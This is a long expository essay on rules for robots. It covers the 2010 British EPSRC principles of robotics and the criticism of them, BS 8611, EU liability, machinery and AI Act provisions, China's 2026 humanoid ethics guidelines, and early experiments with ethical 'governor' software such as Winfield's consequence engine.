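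Built-in rules could still be useful even if the second argument is right. A manufacturer that is responsible for what its robot does may want to build in a rule that keeps the robot from hurting anyone. Boden and colleagues accept something like this when they write that people can design robots' actions to comply with human laws. They reject only the idea that such a rule would make the robot responsible.

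### The five rules

Boden and colleagues give each rule in a "semi-legal" version and a looser one for the general public. Bryson explains that the first three rules were meant to correct Asimov's three laws, in the same order.

The first rule states that nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, "except in the interests of national security". It puts the responsibility on the designer, whereas Asimov's First Law put it on the robot. Boden and colleagues compare robots to knives, which can spread butter or stab someone. Almost any robot could be used to cause harm, so the rule restricts only the purpose of the design. Edwards's draft had prohibited robots designed "to kill", and a reader of her blog pointed out that this would rule out automated abattoirs. The published version avoids this problem by mentioning only humans.

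Bryson says most of the participants would have preferred a complete ban on robot weapons. But armies were already using them, and the group was persuaded that opening with a principle everyone knew to be false would reduce its influence. The rule still applies to civilian life. Boden and colleagues thought the public would not accept robots as safe without it, even though it would cost manufacturers some business.

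The second rule replaces Asimov's law of obedience. It makes humans the responsible agents, who should design and operate robots to comply with existing laws and fundamental rights, including privacy. Boden and colleagues were concerned that designers are not lawyers and that a robot doing its job as well as possible may violate someone's rights, though they did not expect anyone to build a criminal robot on purpose. Their example is a robot that watches a vulnerable person day and night and sends the information to a hospital. This may be medically useful, but the person also has the right to privacy and to refuse treatment.

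They suggest that designers give a robot an off-switch and limit how long it keeps its data. Louis could use such a switch to stop his robot from watching him, but then it could not help him up if he fell. Bryson adds that a household robot can pick up a family's conversations and daily routine. The family may come to think of it as a pet and forget that it can send all this to a company's servers.

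The same rule gives duties to owners and users. For example, parents who buy a robot for their child to play with may be responsible for supervising the child.

Asimov's Third Law requires a robot to protect itself. Bryson objects that robots have no selves to protect, and the corresponding British rule instead protects people from badly made robots. It classes robots as products, whose makers should use processes that assure their safety and security. Boden and colleagues point to existing tests and standards for toys and household appliances, and also call for protection against hackers. Bryson also wanted to stop companies from avoiding liability by claiming that a robot is unique. She thinks a manufacturer should be exactly as responsible for a faulty robot as for a faulty car or power tool.

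Edwards's draft of this rule had allowed robots a reasonable ability to protect themselves. The group removed a phrase on self-defence because it did not want owners or manufacturers to arm robots, for instance with tasers against thieves and vandals. Boden and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than existing law, under which a court would ask whether the owner had committed an offence such as assault. Murphy and Woods wanted a robot to be able to stop at the edge of a hole. The change should not prevent such harmless self-protection, but the final rule gives no guidance about it.

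Comparing robots to appliances also makes safety look simpler than it is. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, argues that safety depends on a robot's task, which may be hard to identify when the robot is part of a complex system. Testing the Unimate alone, for example, would not have revealed the gaps in the rail or the steel pole that contributed to the die-cast operator's death in 1984.

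The two rules the group added to Edwards's draft have no equivalent in Asimov. One is that designers should not make robots deceptive to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". Boden and colleagues thought robot toys could comfort people who can't keep a pet. But once someone is attached to a toy, its manufacturer could claim that it has needs and charge for meeting them. Edwards also worried that people with dementia might believe a robot was alive, and that children might look after a robot dog while a real one starved.

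Lyuben Dilov's fictional fourth law required a robot to reveal what it was. The British rule instead requires the robot's makers to give people a way to find out, perhaps through a visible bar code or a public register of what each robot does.

Boden and colleagues found this rule the hardest to express, and its two versions differ in meaning. The semi-legal version requires a robot's machine nature to be transparent, while the popular one says only that makers should not use an illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable people. If a woman with dementia takes comfort from a robot cat that she believes is real, and nobody profits from her mistake, the popular version allows the cat even though its machine nature is hardly transparent to her.

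Some roboticists object that a robot must deceive people to make them feel less lonely. Bryson replies that researchers can test this claim. She doubts it, because people become emotionally involved with fictional characters without being deceived. If deception did turn out to be necessary, she thinks people could then debate whether the benefits justified it.

The last rule requires that people be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot. The group thought robots should be treated like cars, for which Britain keeps a register of the people responsible, rather than like dogs and cats, whose owners did not have to register in 2010. If an unattended robot damaged somebody's house, the householder could look up the person responsible, ask them to stop it and claim compensation. Boden and colleagues suggest either a licence and a central register, as for cars, or a searchable online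 licence for every robot, naming its manufacturer and the person who acquired it. The requirement might apply only to robots that go outdoors or work in places such as schools and hospitals.

A register would tell an injured person whom to approach first, but it would not settle who was at fault. If a robot malfunctioned partly because of its design and partly because its user had modified it, the designer and the user might both have to pay. As drones spread, some countries began to require licences for them. Bryson saw both developments as evidence that the group had identified a real problem.

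The seven messages are for the research community and the robot industry. The first says robots could greatly benefit society and encourages responsible research. It was originally the "0th" rule, a numbering that recalls Asimov's Zeroth Law. Others say roboticists should keep to high standards, respond to public concerns, and learn from law, philosophy, the social sciences and the arts. One asks whether researchers should publish everything openly, since inexperienced hackers might use free software to control robots. Another commits roboticists to contacting journalists who publish errors.

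Several of the messages are more about roboticists' reputation than their conduct. According to the commentary, a few irresponsible colleagues could leave roboticists in the same position as genetic modification scientists, whose statements to the press no longer had any effect.

### The criticism and the Sheffield review

The AISB, a British society for AI research, held a workshop in Sheffield on 4 April 2016 to review the principles. In an open call, the organisers asked whether the principles were correct, covered all the important issues and were useful in practice. They received fourteen commentaries and accepted them all, according to *Ethical principles of robotics* (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017). The organisers included Winfield and Bryson, who had helped to write the principles, and Noel Sharkey, who strongly opposed the exception for weapons.

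*Reflections on the EPSRC principles of robotics* concludes that the principles lack a definition of a robot that is clear yet flexible enough to cover future machines. In 2010 a reader of Edwards's blog had asked whether a watch or a remote-controlled drone would count as a robot. The lack of a definition matters most for the register, because owners have to know whether to register a machine.

In *Robots are not just tools* (2017), Tony Prescott, a Sheffield roboticist who chaired the workshop, disputes the claim that robots are just tools. He accepts that most current robots are little more than that, but points out that the text moves from calling robots "multi-use tools" to "just tools", which excludes the possibility that they are also something else, such as companions. He also separates what robots are from how people see them, which gives four possible situations.

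| | People see robots only as tools | People see robots as more than tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots are only tools** | The main risk is that designers deceive users | People may value a relationship with a robot, or believe that it suffers |
| **Robots have some mental capacities** | People may make a robot suffer without realising it | People have to live alongside a new kind of being |

Prescott argues that the British principles deal only with the situation at the top left. To show that people may see more than a tool in an obvious machine, even when nobody has hidden what it is, he cites a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. People who watched a simple animation of moving geometric shapes described the shapes as living beings, mostly as people. Similarly, the Tamagotchi, a crude digital pet on a small screen, gave its owners a strong urge to look after it.

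These examples weaken the case for transparency as a protection. If people care for something they know is a machine, a bar code will not stop a company from charging them for the machine's supposed needs. But the examples support the other half of the rule, which prohibits exploiting such feelings.

Prescott also sees no reason to assume that only humans and animals can have real emotions or intelligence. He fears that people who are sure robots are just tools could overlook signs that a robot was suffering or becoming more intelligent than its makers. Prescott discloses that he is a director of a company developing companion robots, so he has a commercial interest in how people regard them.

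Bryson answers that people choose what kind of robot to build. Robots are owned by people or companies, and owning a person would be wrong, so nobody should manufacture a robot that is a person. She thinks building a robot that can suffer would be as unethical as fitting a car with faulty brakes. On this view, "robots are tools" is partly an instruction to designers. It is a good reply to someone who wants to build a robot with feelings, but not to Prescott's worry that somebody might build one without noticing, because designers can follow the instruction only if they can tell whether a robot suffers.

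Michael Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, argues that the principles failed to last because the people at the retreat did not begin with an adequate understanding of what it means to be human. In his subtitle, he asks whether the principles defend an "obsolete human(ism)". Humanism here means the belief that a fixed nature sets human beings apart from the things they use.

The line between a person and a tool is not always clear. Butler's dissenting Erewhonian regarded machines as extra limbs, and if a man's robotic arm learns to interpret signals from his nerves and then knocks somebody over, it is not obvious whether he did it or his tool did. But the principles do not depend on a full account of what a human is. To assign responsibility, it is enough that people and companies can understand a rule and pay compensation, and a robot cannot.

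In *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2017) agreed with the general direction of the principles but thought they confused law with ethics. An action can be legal but unethical, or ethical but illegal. A designer who reads that robots "should" be safe may think this is optional, although the law already requires it for anything she sells. The principles also miss the chance to ask for more than the law does. Müller objects in particular to the phrase "as far as is practicable" in the rule about complying with the law, because nobody may break the law just because compliance is impractical. The version for the general public leaves the phrase out, so it is stricter than the semi-legal one.

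Edwards partly answered this in 2010 when she wrote that the rules were not for lawyers or meant as legislation. Bryson similarly thought that existing law should be adequate, and that the aim was to make this clear. But designers who are not lawyers are the most likely to confuse a legal duty with a recommendation. Müller's claim that the principles add nothing to the law is less convincing, because the ban on armed self-defence adds to it, and a register of robots would too. However, the ban appears only in the commentary, where a busy designer might never see it.

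Sharkey challenged the exception for national security on ethical, legal and other grounds in *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill* (2017). He had campaigned on the subject for years. In August 2009 he told Times Higher Education that the military had "a strange view of AI based on science fiction" (*Danger, danger*, 2009). In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, he later called for a prohibition on robots that move about freely and select their own human targets.

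The exception to the weapons rule does not distinguish robots that choose their own targets from drones whose targets a human operator chooses. With a drone, it is fairly clear who decided to kill. An officer who sends out a robot that chooses for itself may not know whom it will attack, which makes it harder to apply the rule that humans are responsible. Müller thinks that humans remain responsible even then. He also questions the weapons rule itself. States may legally design weapons to kill, so he wants a special argument for why robotic ones are wrong, and he suggests that refusing to work on them may not be ethical.

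Bryson defends the exception as a compromise with what governments were already doing. In a 2023 note, she adds that the rule would still keep lethal robots out of policing, because police may kill only in self-defence and a robot has no self to defend. This reasoning is incomplete, since police may also use force to protect other people. A stronger argument is that a robot can be repaired, so it can wait in situations where a human officer might have to shoot.

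At the end of the workshop, the participants discussed and voted on fourteen proposed changes and comments. Prescott and Szollosy report that nine were adopted by majority vote, but in their breakdown only seven appear to have had a majority, six with at least 67% in favour and one with 53%. Several others received between 33% and 47%. All these percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 15, so the number of voters may have been very small.

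The participants agreed unanimously that the principles should be amended "through a thorough and inclusive process". Nobody had amended them by 2017, when the journal *Connection Science* printed them with only minor corrections of grammar and consistency. Bryson argues that a policy, like a constitution, should be hard to change, and that only a text with at least as much effort behind it should replace this one. Stability helps manufacturers plan products. But the original effort was a two-and-a-half-day retreat and some further work by the participants, which a more inclusive process could easily match.

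### What became of the principles

The principles were never binding. Boden and colleagues called them a living document, intended to inform debate, and Bryson wrote in 2016 that she would like them to become law but had not found a way to make that happen. They first reached a wider audience through an article by Winfield in *New Scientist* in 2011. In 2015, Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark cited them in an influential paper on research priorities for AI.

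The principles' clearest practical use was in BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, published in April 2016. Its opening principles, as quoted in Robohub's *What's new in robotics this week*, repeat almost word for word the rules on weapons, human responsibility and finding the responsible person. The quoted rule on weapons leaves out the exception for national security, the part Sharkey objected to most. According to Bryson, the standard also lists deception and anthropomorphism (treating a thing as if it were human) as hazards.

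In her 2023 note, Bryson goes further and describes the 2019 AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which 50 countries including China accepted, as essentially the five British principles in a slightly different order. The main difference, in her view, is that the OECD replaced the rule about weapons with one about human wellbeing. She helped to write the British principles, so she is not a neutral judge of their influence. Another committee could also easily have arrived at safety, transparency and human responsibility without reading them.

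## What turned principles into standards and law after 2012?

Neither the British principles nor any earlier principles for robots were legally binding. After 2012, standards bodies and legislators began to turn some of the same ideas into design guidance, and later into legal duties. Robots had also become more capable, and some were moving among people who had never agreed to be near one.

### Better machines, and more of them

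Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large sets of examples, greatly improved machine vision. In a leading image-recognition contest in 2012, the network AlexNet had an error rate of about 15%, while its nearest rival had about 26%. Engineers no longer had to write down what a person looks like, but they could not say exactly what a trained network would classify as a person.

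Nevada licensed Google to test self-driving cars on public roads in 2012. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Like Asimov's robot with the poisoned milk, the car did not identify the harm it was about to cause. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but not Uber.

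Walking robots also became cheaper. Boston Dynamics began selling its four-legged Spot for $74,500 in 2020, and in 2024 the Chinese company Unitree offered a small humanoid, the G1, from $16,000.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counts factory robots every year. The figures up to 2022 come from its earlier reports. Those for 2024 come mainly from Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025), and the latest figures and forecasts come from the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

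| Year | Factory robots installed | Factory robots in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About 159,000 | About 1.2 million |
| 2018 | About 422,000 | About 2.4 million |
| 2022 | About 553,000 | About 3.9 million |
| 2024 | 542,000 | About 4.7 million |
| 2025 | More than 600,000 | 5 million |
| 2026 (forecast) | 655,000 | |
| 2029 (forecast) | 806,000 | |

China accounted for 354,000 of the robots installed in 2025, or 59%. Robots outside factories are now far more numerous, though most are small. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports 2025 sales of 34.2 million consumer robots and almost 250,000 professional service robots. Nearly half of the professional robots were for transport and logistics. These figures cover a sample of 238 suppliers that changes every year, so IFR strongly discourages comparing them with figures from earlier editions.

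Humanoids are still a small part of this. IFR puts worldwide sales of full-size humanoids in 2025 at about 7,000, and says most current uses are specialised and often need a remote human operator. But output in China is growing fast. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper, an industry ministry official said in October that the country had made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expected to make more than 100,000 in the full year. Comparing that forecast with IFR's figure would exaggerate the growth, because IFR counts sales of robots taller than 140 centimetres for commercial work, while the Chinese figure is for production and may include much smaller machines.

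The dates suggest that different machines prompted different rules. Europe's legislators began work when self-driving cars were in the news and a humanoid still cost as much as a house. China's rules on emotional dependence came after its companies had started selling humanoids as companions.

### A standard for ethical risk

Standards bodies began with physical danger. In 2014 ISO published ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots that covers hazards such as collisions and unstable machines. It would help stop a robot from dropping someone it was lifting, but would not help decide whether the robot should call that person's family. BS 8611, a British standard from 2016 that borrowed from the EPSRC principles, applies the same approach to ethical harm, which it defines broadly as anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being, society or the environment.

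The designer first looks for ethical hazards. The standard lists about twenty, including loss of privacy, deception and addiction. For each one, she estimates how often people will be exposed to it and how serious the harm would be. She then changes the design to reduce the risk and checks the result, for instance by asking users. In Louis's case, one hazard is that a robot watching for falls sees everything else he does. The designer might have the robot analyse its pictures on board, delete them within minutes, and send out only an alarm. She would then ask people like Louis whether they could relax with the robot in the room.

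This procedure is much more useful to an engineer than an instruction to respect privacy, but it helps less when two risks conflict. A robot that stays out of the bathroom protects Louis's privacy but will miss a fall there, and the standard provides no common scale for comparing an hour of embarrassment with an hour spent lying on the floor. The designer can at least record her choice and her reasons so that others can question them.

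BS 8611 is also a guide, so manufacturers can ignore its recommendations unless a customer, such as a hospital, writes them into a contract. A laboratory cannot fail a robot on a criterion such as dignity. The British Standards Institution kept BS 8611 as a guide when it revised it in 2023.

Park (2026), a Korean professor of automotive engineering, wants more testable requirements in *Safety must come before profits in deploying humanoids*. He would translate Asimov's laws into figures for sensor accuracy and response speed, and into reliable emergency stops. His example of a bad instruction is "work quickly but safely", which a person interprets by looking at the situation but which gives a machine two conflicting goals. A speed limit near people would remove that conflict. A designer could not use such a simple rule to decide how much affection a robot may display towards a lonely man.

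### The European Parliament and the electronic person

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The Legal Affairs Committee, to which Prescott and Szollosy attribute the resolution, had approved the text in January, but the February vote was by the whole Parliament. The resolution asked the European Commission to propose legislation, because the Parliament cannot do so itself. It was not a law, and the Commission could refuse the request if it gave reasons.

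The text's first recital, or introductory clause, cites Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the golem of Prague and Čapek's robots as evidence that people have long imagined building intelligent machines. Under a later recital, Asimov's laws have to apply to the designers, producers and operators of robots, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. An earlier draft by the rapporteur, the Luxembourg politician Mady Delvaux, had applied them to these people only until robots became self-aware, if they ever did. The Parliament removed that condition. On this point its position was close to that of the British group, which had also rewritten Asimov's laws as rules for people.

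The two differ on responsibility. The British principles class robots as products, whereas the resolution states that the more autonomous a robot is, the less anyone can regard it as a simple tool in the hands of its maker, owner or user. The Parliament was worried about a gap in the product liability rules of the time, which required an injured person to prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between them. If a robot had learned its harmful behaviour after leaving the factory, the person might be unable to show that it was defective when the manufacturer sold it.

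The resolution listed several remedies for the Commission to examine. Owners or producers might have to buy insurance, as drivers do, and a fund would pay for damage that no policy covered. A registration number would link each robot to its fund. People who paid into the fund might face only limited liability. The last remedy was a special legal status "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would be electronic persons, "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

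The Parliament therefore asked the Commission only to study electronic personhood. In the same resolution, it insisted that, at least for the present, a human must be responsible, not a robot. Once identified, the people responsible should be liable in proportion to the instructions they had given the robot and to its autonomy, and the longer someone had trained a robot, the greater their share should be. An annex contained a code of conduct for engineers and model licences for designers and users. Under it, designers were to build in an obvious way to switch a robot off and make sure people could recognise a robot as a robot, a duty that Lyuben Dilov's fictional law had placed on the robot itself.

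Most of this attracted little attention. Prescott and Szollosy noted at the time that the popular media found the "electronic person" the most controversial part. They recalled that participants in their Sheffield workshop had already argued fiercely over whether robots could be more than tools.

In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, law, medicine and ethics published an open letter asking the Commission to reject legal personhood for robots. They argued that the Parliament had overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do, misunderstood what it means for a machine to learn, and let science fiction and sensational news reports distort its view. They also objected to each possible legal model. A robot with the legal status of a human would acquire rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with human rights law. If its status were modelled on a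 company's, humans would have to represent and direct it. A trust, in which somebody manages property for somebody else's benefit, would also need a human manager in the end.

The objection about human rights is the weakest of these, since legislators can create a legal person with some capacities but no right to dignity, as they did with companies. The comparison with companies raises a harder problem, because a company acts through its directors, and a robot would also need somebody to hire its lawyer and manage its money. That would usually be the owner or the manufacturer, whom an injured person could sue even if the robot had no legal status.

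Suppose a robot has a fund of €100,000 and drops a patient, who then needs care costing €1 million. If only the robot is liable, the patient is €900,000 short, however rich the manufacturer is. If the law requires the owner to carry €1 million of insurance, the patient receives the whole sum and the robot need not be a legal person. Supporters of the new status could reply that the fund might be larger, or that the manufacturer might remain liable as well. But then the insurance or the manufacturer would pay, and the robot's personhood would only provide a convenient party to name in the claim.

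The Commission did not take up the proposal, leaving it out of its April 2018 AI strategy. In 2019, an expert group it had appointed concluded that robots did not need legal personality, because existing persons or organisations could and should answer for any harm robots caused. In October 2020, the Parliament itself accepted that AI systems did not need legal personality.

Instead, the Commission tried to make it easier to sue people. In 2022 it proposed a directive on AI liability that would have let courts sometimes presume that a person's fault had caused the harm. Member states could not agree, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. A revision of the product liability rules passed in 2024 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, takes account of a product's ability to keep learning,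 and lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The revision addresses the gap that had worried the Parliament in 2017 and keeps liability with the manufacturer.

### What European law requires of robot makers

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 comes closest to a general law on robot safety. It replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. It places duties on manufacturers, importers and distributors, and a manufacturer that does not meet them may not sell the machine in the EU. The Regulation excludes some products, including many electrical household appliances, which other safety laws cover.

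Much of it continues the tradition of fences and interlocks, but some requirements cover machines that change their own behaviour. The manufacturer must assess hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, that may appear as the machine learns. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Where software performs a safety function by machine learning, an independent body must examine it, not just the manufacturer.

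Other requirements apply to robots that share a space with people. Designers must prevent both dangerous contact and the psychological stress that working beside the machine may cause. Such a machine should respond to people appropriately, in words or gestures if necessary, and communicate what it is about to do and why. Murphy and Woods had asked for something similar in their second law in 2009. The EURON roadmap had not resolved the conflict between privacy and the tracing of accidents, but the Regulation does so for one kind of data. Manufacturers must make it possible to record the data behind a machine's safety decisions and keep them for a year, and may use them only to show the authorities that the machine complies.

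The AI Act of 2024 covers AI software, whether or not it runs in a robot. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI that exploits people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This turns part of the British rule on deceptive robots into law, though the ban probably doesn't cover a mildly manipulative robot pet. Since August 2026, providers of AI that interacts directly with people have had to make sure those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. It probably is obvious with a wheeled robot such as Care-O-bot, but may not be with a humanoid that has silicone skin.

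As adopted in 2024, the Act applies its heaviest duties to high-risk AI, which includes the safety components of products that already need an independent check. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee and stop it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The later date is therefore the relevant one for robots.

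### China's guidelines of November 2026

China, which makes and installs more robots than any other country, has moved from voluntary texts towards compulsory ones. In 2024 Shanghai published governance guidelines for humanoid robots that companies and institutions could choose to sign, according to Xinmin Weekly (2025). In the same magazine, the scholar Yang Qingfeng argued against seeing humanoids purely as tools. He wanted designers to fix some values in the machine but leave it room to learn unsupervised and develop as a "potential other".

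The national guidelines that the science ministry issued on 30 November 2026 are a good deal more cautious. The artificial intelligence subcommittee of China's national ethics committee wrote them for people who research and develop intelligent robots. Global Times lists five principles:

1. Put people first and improve their well-being.
2. Keep robots safe, controllable and under human oversight.
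3. Protect privacy and collect no more data than necessary.
4. Be fair and inclusive.
5. Take responsibility, and make failures traceable.

At this level the guidelines resemble many earlier lists, but they are more specific about identity and control. A robot must carry an easily recognisable mark identifying it as a robot, and it must not hide its non-human nature or imitate a person closely enough to mislead people. Humans must be able to intervene in its decisions, take control, and pause, adjust or end what it is doing.

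Under China's ethics guidelines for intelligent robots, as summarized in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* by the Chinese technology site ITHome, developers should use a robot's degree of autonomy to grade its risk and decide how closely people must supervise it. For robots that continue to learn, developers have to define which decisions the robot may make alone and when a human must confirm. A major update or a new use requires a new risk assessment. So the guidelines allow Yang's unsupervised learning only within limits that people can monitor.

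The guidelines call for human control, including the power to stop a robot, but don't specify which human should have it. If Louis pauses his robot while he is lying on the floor, he meets the requirement, but nobody will come to help him. A daughter-in-law who can override him from her phone would also meet the requirement.

The rules on emotion address companies' commercial incentive to make users attached to their robots. Developers of robots for long-term companionship must assess whether users will become attached and find it hard to leave, and must provide a way to end the relationship. They may not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment. This is easier to check than a ban on manipulation, since an inspector can ask what a company trained its software to maximise, although a company could still get much the same result by training for "user satisfaction".

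The guidelines probably do not bind anyone by themselves. In *《脑机接口研究伦理指引》和《人—非人动物嵌合体研究伦理指引》发布* (2024), China's Ministry of Science and Technology offered researchers the same subcommittee's guidelines on brain–computer interfaces for reference. But the robot guidelines may have an indirect effect. The ministry's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), a set of trial measures on ethics review, makes companies and research institutes responsible for reviewing their own work and requires those doing ethically sensitive AI research to set up a committee. The guidelines now give these committees an official list of questions to ask about a robot.

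### The plan for a compulsory humanoid standard

Two days later, on 2 December, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a consultation on ethical design requirements for humanoids. It was asking for opinions on a plan to draft a mandatory national standard, as 周 and 张 (2026) explain in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The public could comment from 3 to 9 December. Some reports made the plan sound more advanced than it was. The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026), for example, refers to draft rules.

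The ministry consulted at the same time on eight other mandatory standards for humanoids, including electrical and mechanical safety. 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026) reports that the plan allows 18 months to draft each of the nine standards. If the ministry approves the plan soon and the drafters take the full 18 months, a text will be ready around the middle of 2028. Manufacturers would then normally get time to adapt.

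Under the plan, the ethics standard would require a humanoid to keep reminding people that it is a robot for as long as it is on. It would need its user's active confirmation before any intimate physical contact, and a control that turns off its emotional mode with one touch. It could not encourage users to depend on it emotionally. Manufacturers would have to encrypt biometric data, protect privacy automatically in private settings, delete data on time, and erase everything irreversibly when the robot is scrapped. Each machine would carry a unique code that nobody can alter, an idea similar to the register the British group suggested in 2010.

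Several of these items are already close to testable. A laboratory can press the button and check whether the emotional mode turns off, or try to recover data from a scrapped robot. "Excessive" companionship is harder to test, because a widow who talks to her robot for four hours a day may be neglecting her friends or may have none left. The drafters will have to set a number of hours, find a sign of dependence that a machine can detect, or leave the word vague and let officials interpret it. Constant reminders could also be cruel to a person with dementia, who might be as upset by each one as by the first. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) describes reminders at switch-on and then at intervals, which would be gentler than a continuous signal. The final text may require either.

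The same report explains why the ministry might be in a hurry. In June the Chinese company UBTech unveiled humanoid companions with silicone skin that can display and recognise more than 20 emotional states, at prices up to about $137,000. China also hopes that robots will help to care for its ageing population. Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*, an aggregated news report, names UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot as participants in the drafting, so companies that profit from users' attachment may be helping to write the rules. Their engineers know what is feasible, but the companies have reason to prefer a button that few users will press over a limit on what they can sell.

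The ethics standard is one part of a much larger programme. In August the ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Most would cover areas such as testing, interfaces and performance. Manufacturers already want many of these, because common interfaces make parts cheaper. Ethical requirements usually add to their costs, which is a good reason to make them compulsory.

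### Who has to do what

In early December 2026, only some of these texts impose duties that a court or an authority can enforce.

| Text | Addressed to | Position |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | Designers and manufacturers | Voluntary guidance |
| European Parliament resolution, 2017 | European Commission | A request, never binding |
| EU AI Act, bans and disclosure | Mainly providers of AI | Binding now |
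| EU product liability rules | Mainly manufacturers | For products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers, importers, distributors | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in products | Mainly providers of AI | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| Chinese ethics review measures, 2023 | Companies and research institutes | Binding now |
| Chinese robot guidelines, 2026 | Researchers and developers | Probably guidance only |
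| Chinese export controls on some legged robots | Exporters | Licences needed from 29 December 2026 |
| Chinese ethics standard for humanoids | Developers, manufacturers, operators and others | A plan to draft it |

The export controls are the only entry written with military use in mind. Global Times reports that the Chinese government considers certain legged robots, joints and software suitable for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The controls restrict who may buy such a machine abroad but not what it may do. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, as South Korea's charter would have done. 72news.ru reports that a humanoid soldier was due to appear in public for the first time at an air show in Zhuhai from 7 to 13 December.

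All the binding duties fall on people and companies, and they leave Louis's manufacturer with much to decide. Suppose it sells his model of robot to a man in the Netherlands in February 2027. If the Machinery Regulation covers the robot, the company has to show that the robot will not crush him and that somebody can correct it. Data protection law restricts what the company may do with information about his health. If a defect injures him, he can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. But if he falls and orders the robot not to call his family, none of these laws specifies whether it should obey or how long it should wait before calling. The manufacturer will choose a default setting, which he may not be able to change.

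## Why have written rules for the machine itself returned?

Louis's manufacturer could give the robot a written rule about when to call for help, and let the robot apply it, instead of choosing a fixed number of minutes. In 2010 the British group rejected such rules, partly because no robot could interpret ordinary language. Language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to use and respond to ordinary language, have made that objection much weaker. A few engineers built ethical rules into robots without language models, but they had to turn each rule into numbers or formal logic.

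### The robot that hesitated

Alan Winfield, who had helped to write the British rules for people, built a rule into a machine four years later. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot called A, after Asimov, that crosses an arena while avoiding a hole. The hole was a square 60 centimetres wide that existed only in the software. A second robot, H, stood in for a human. It could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it.

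Every half second, a program called a consequence engine simulated about 30 possible next actions for robot A. It predicted how each action would affect both robots over the following ten seconds and scored the danger to each robot. Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a simpler case in which the robot has four options and a score of 0 means safe and 10 means fatal.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
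|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it turns right and risks a slow collision, because the human falls into the hole if it does anything else. Winfield and colleagues point out that this closely matches Asimov's First Law, including the part about inaction.

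Robot A saved robot H every time by driving into its path, which made H turn away. The researchers then added a second robot that was also heading for the hole. In 33 runs, A saved one of the two in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to Winfield's blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). A had enough time to save one, but it sometimes started towards one robot, switched after half a second to the other, and reached neither.

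Speedy in "Runaround" gets stuck between two laws, whereas Winfield's robot, A, had two equally strong claims under the same law. Winfield had deliberately left out any rule for choosing between them, partly because he thought ethicists should write it. But an engineer could have told A to keep to its first choice without deciding who deserved rescue more. A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov's later robots do this. Such a rule would probably have prevented most of the 14 failures.

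Robot A had no general concept of a hole or a human. The researchers gave it the hole's location, and an external camera system tracked the robots. Like Weld and Etzioni's softbots, Robot A applied an exact rule to conditions that somebody had listed. Such a rule is also easy to reverse. In a later experiment, changing one line of code turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one.

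### Governors and the house that would not evacuate

Robohub calls the consequence engine a "governor" because it runs alongside the robot's normal controller and blocks bad actions. Such programs were rare, and Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had given a real robot moral principles.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a governor tested with Asimov's Three Laws as its code, "despite their obvious shortcomings". A robot works near a person in a place with dangerous objects. If the person seems about to walk into danger, one program suggests points where the robot could intercept them, and a simulator predicts the results. The governor then compares the options by the laws in order of priority.

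The researchers tested the governor by model checking, in which a computer examines every possible run of a program. Under each of the three laws, one option can be better than another, worse, or equally good, so two options can compare in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways. They checked these combinations and also sets of three options. The governor chose an option that broke the Third Law only when every alternative broke the First or the Second.

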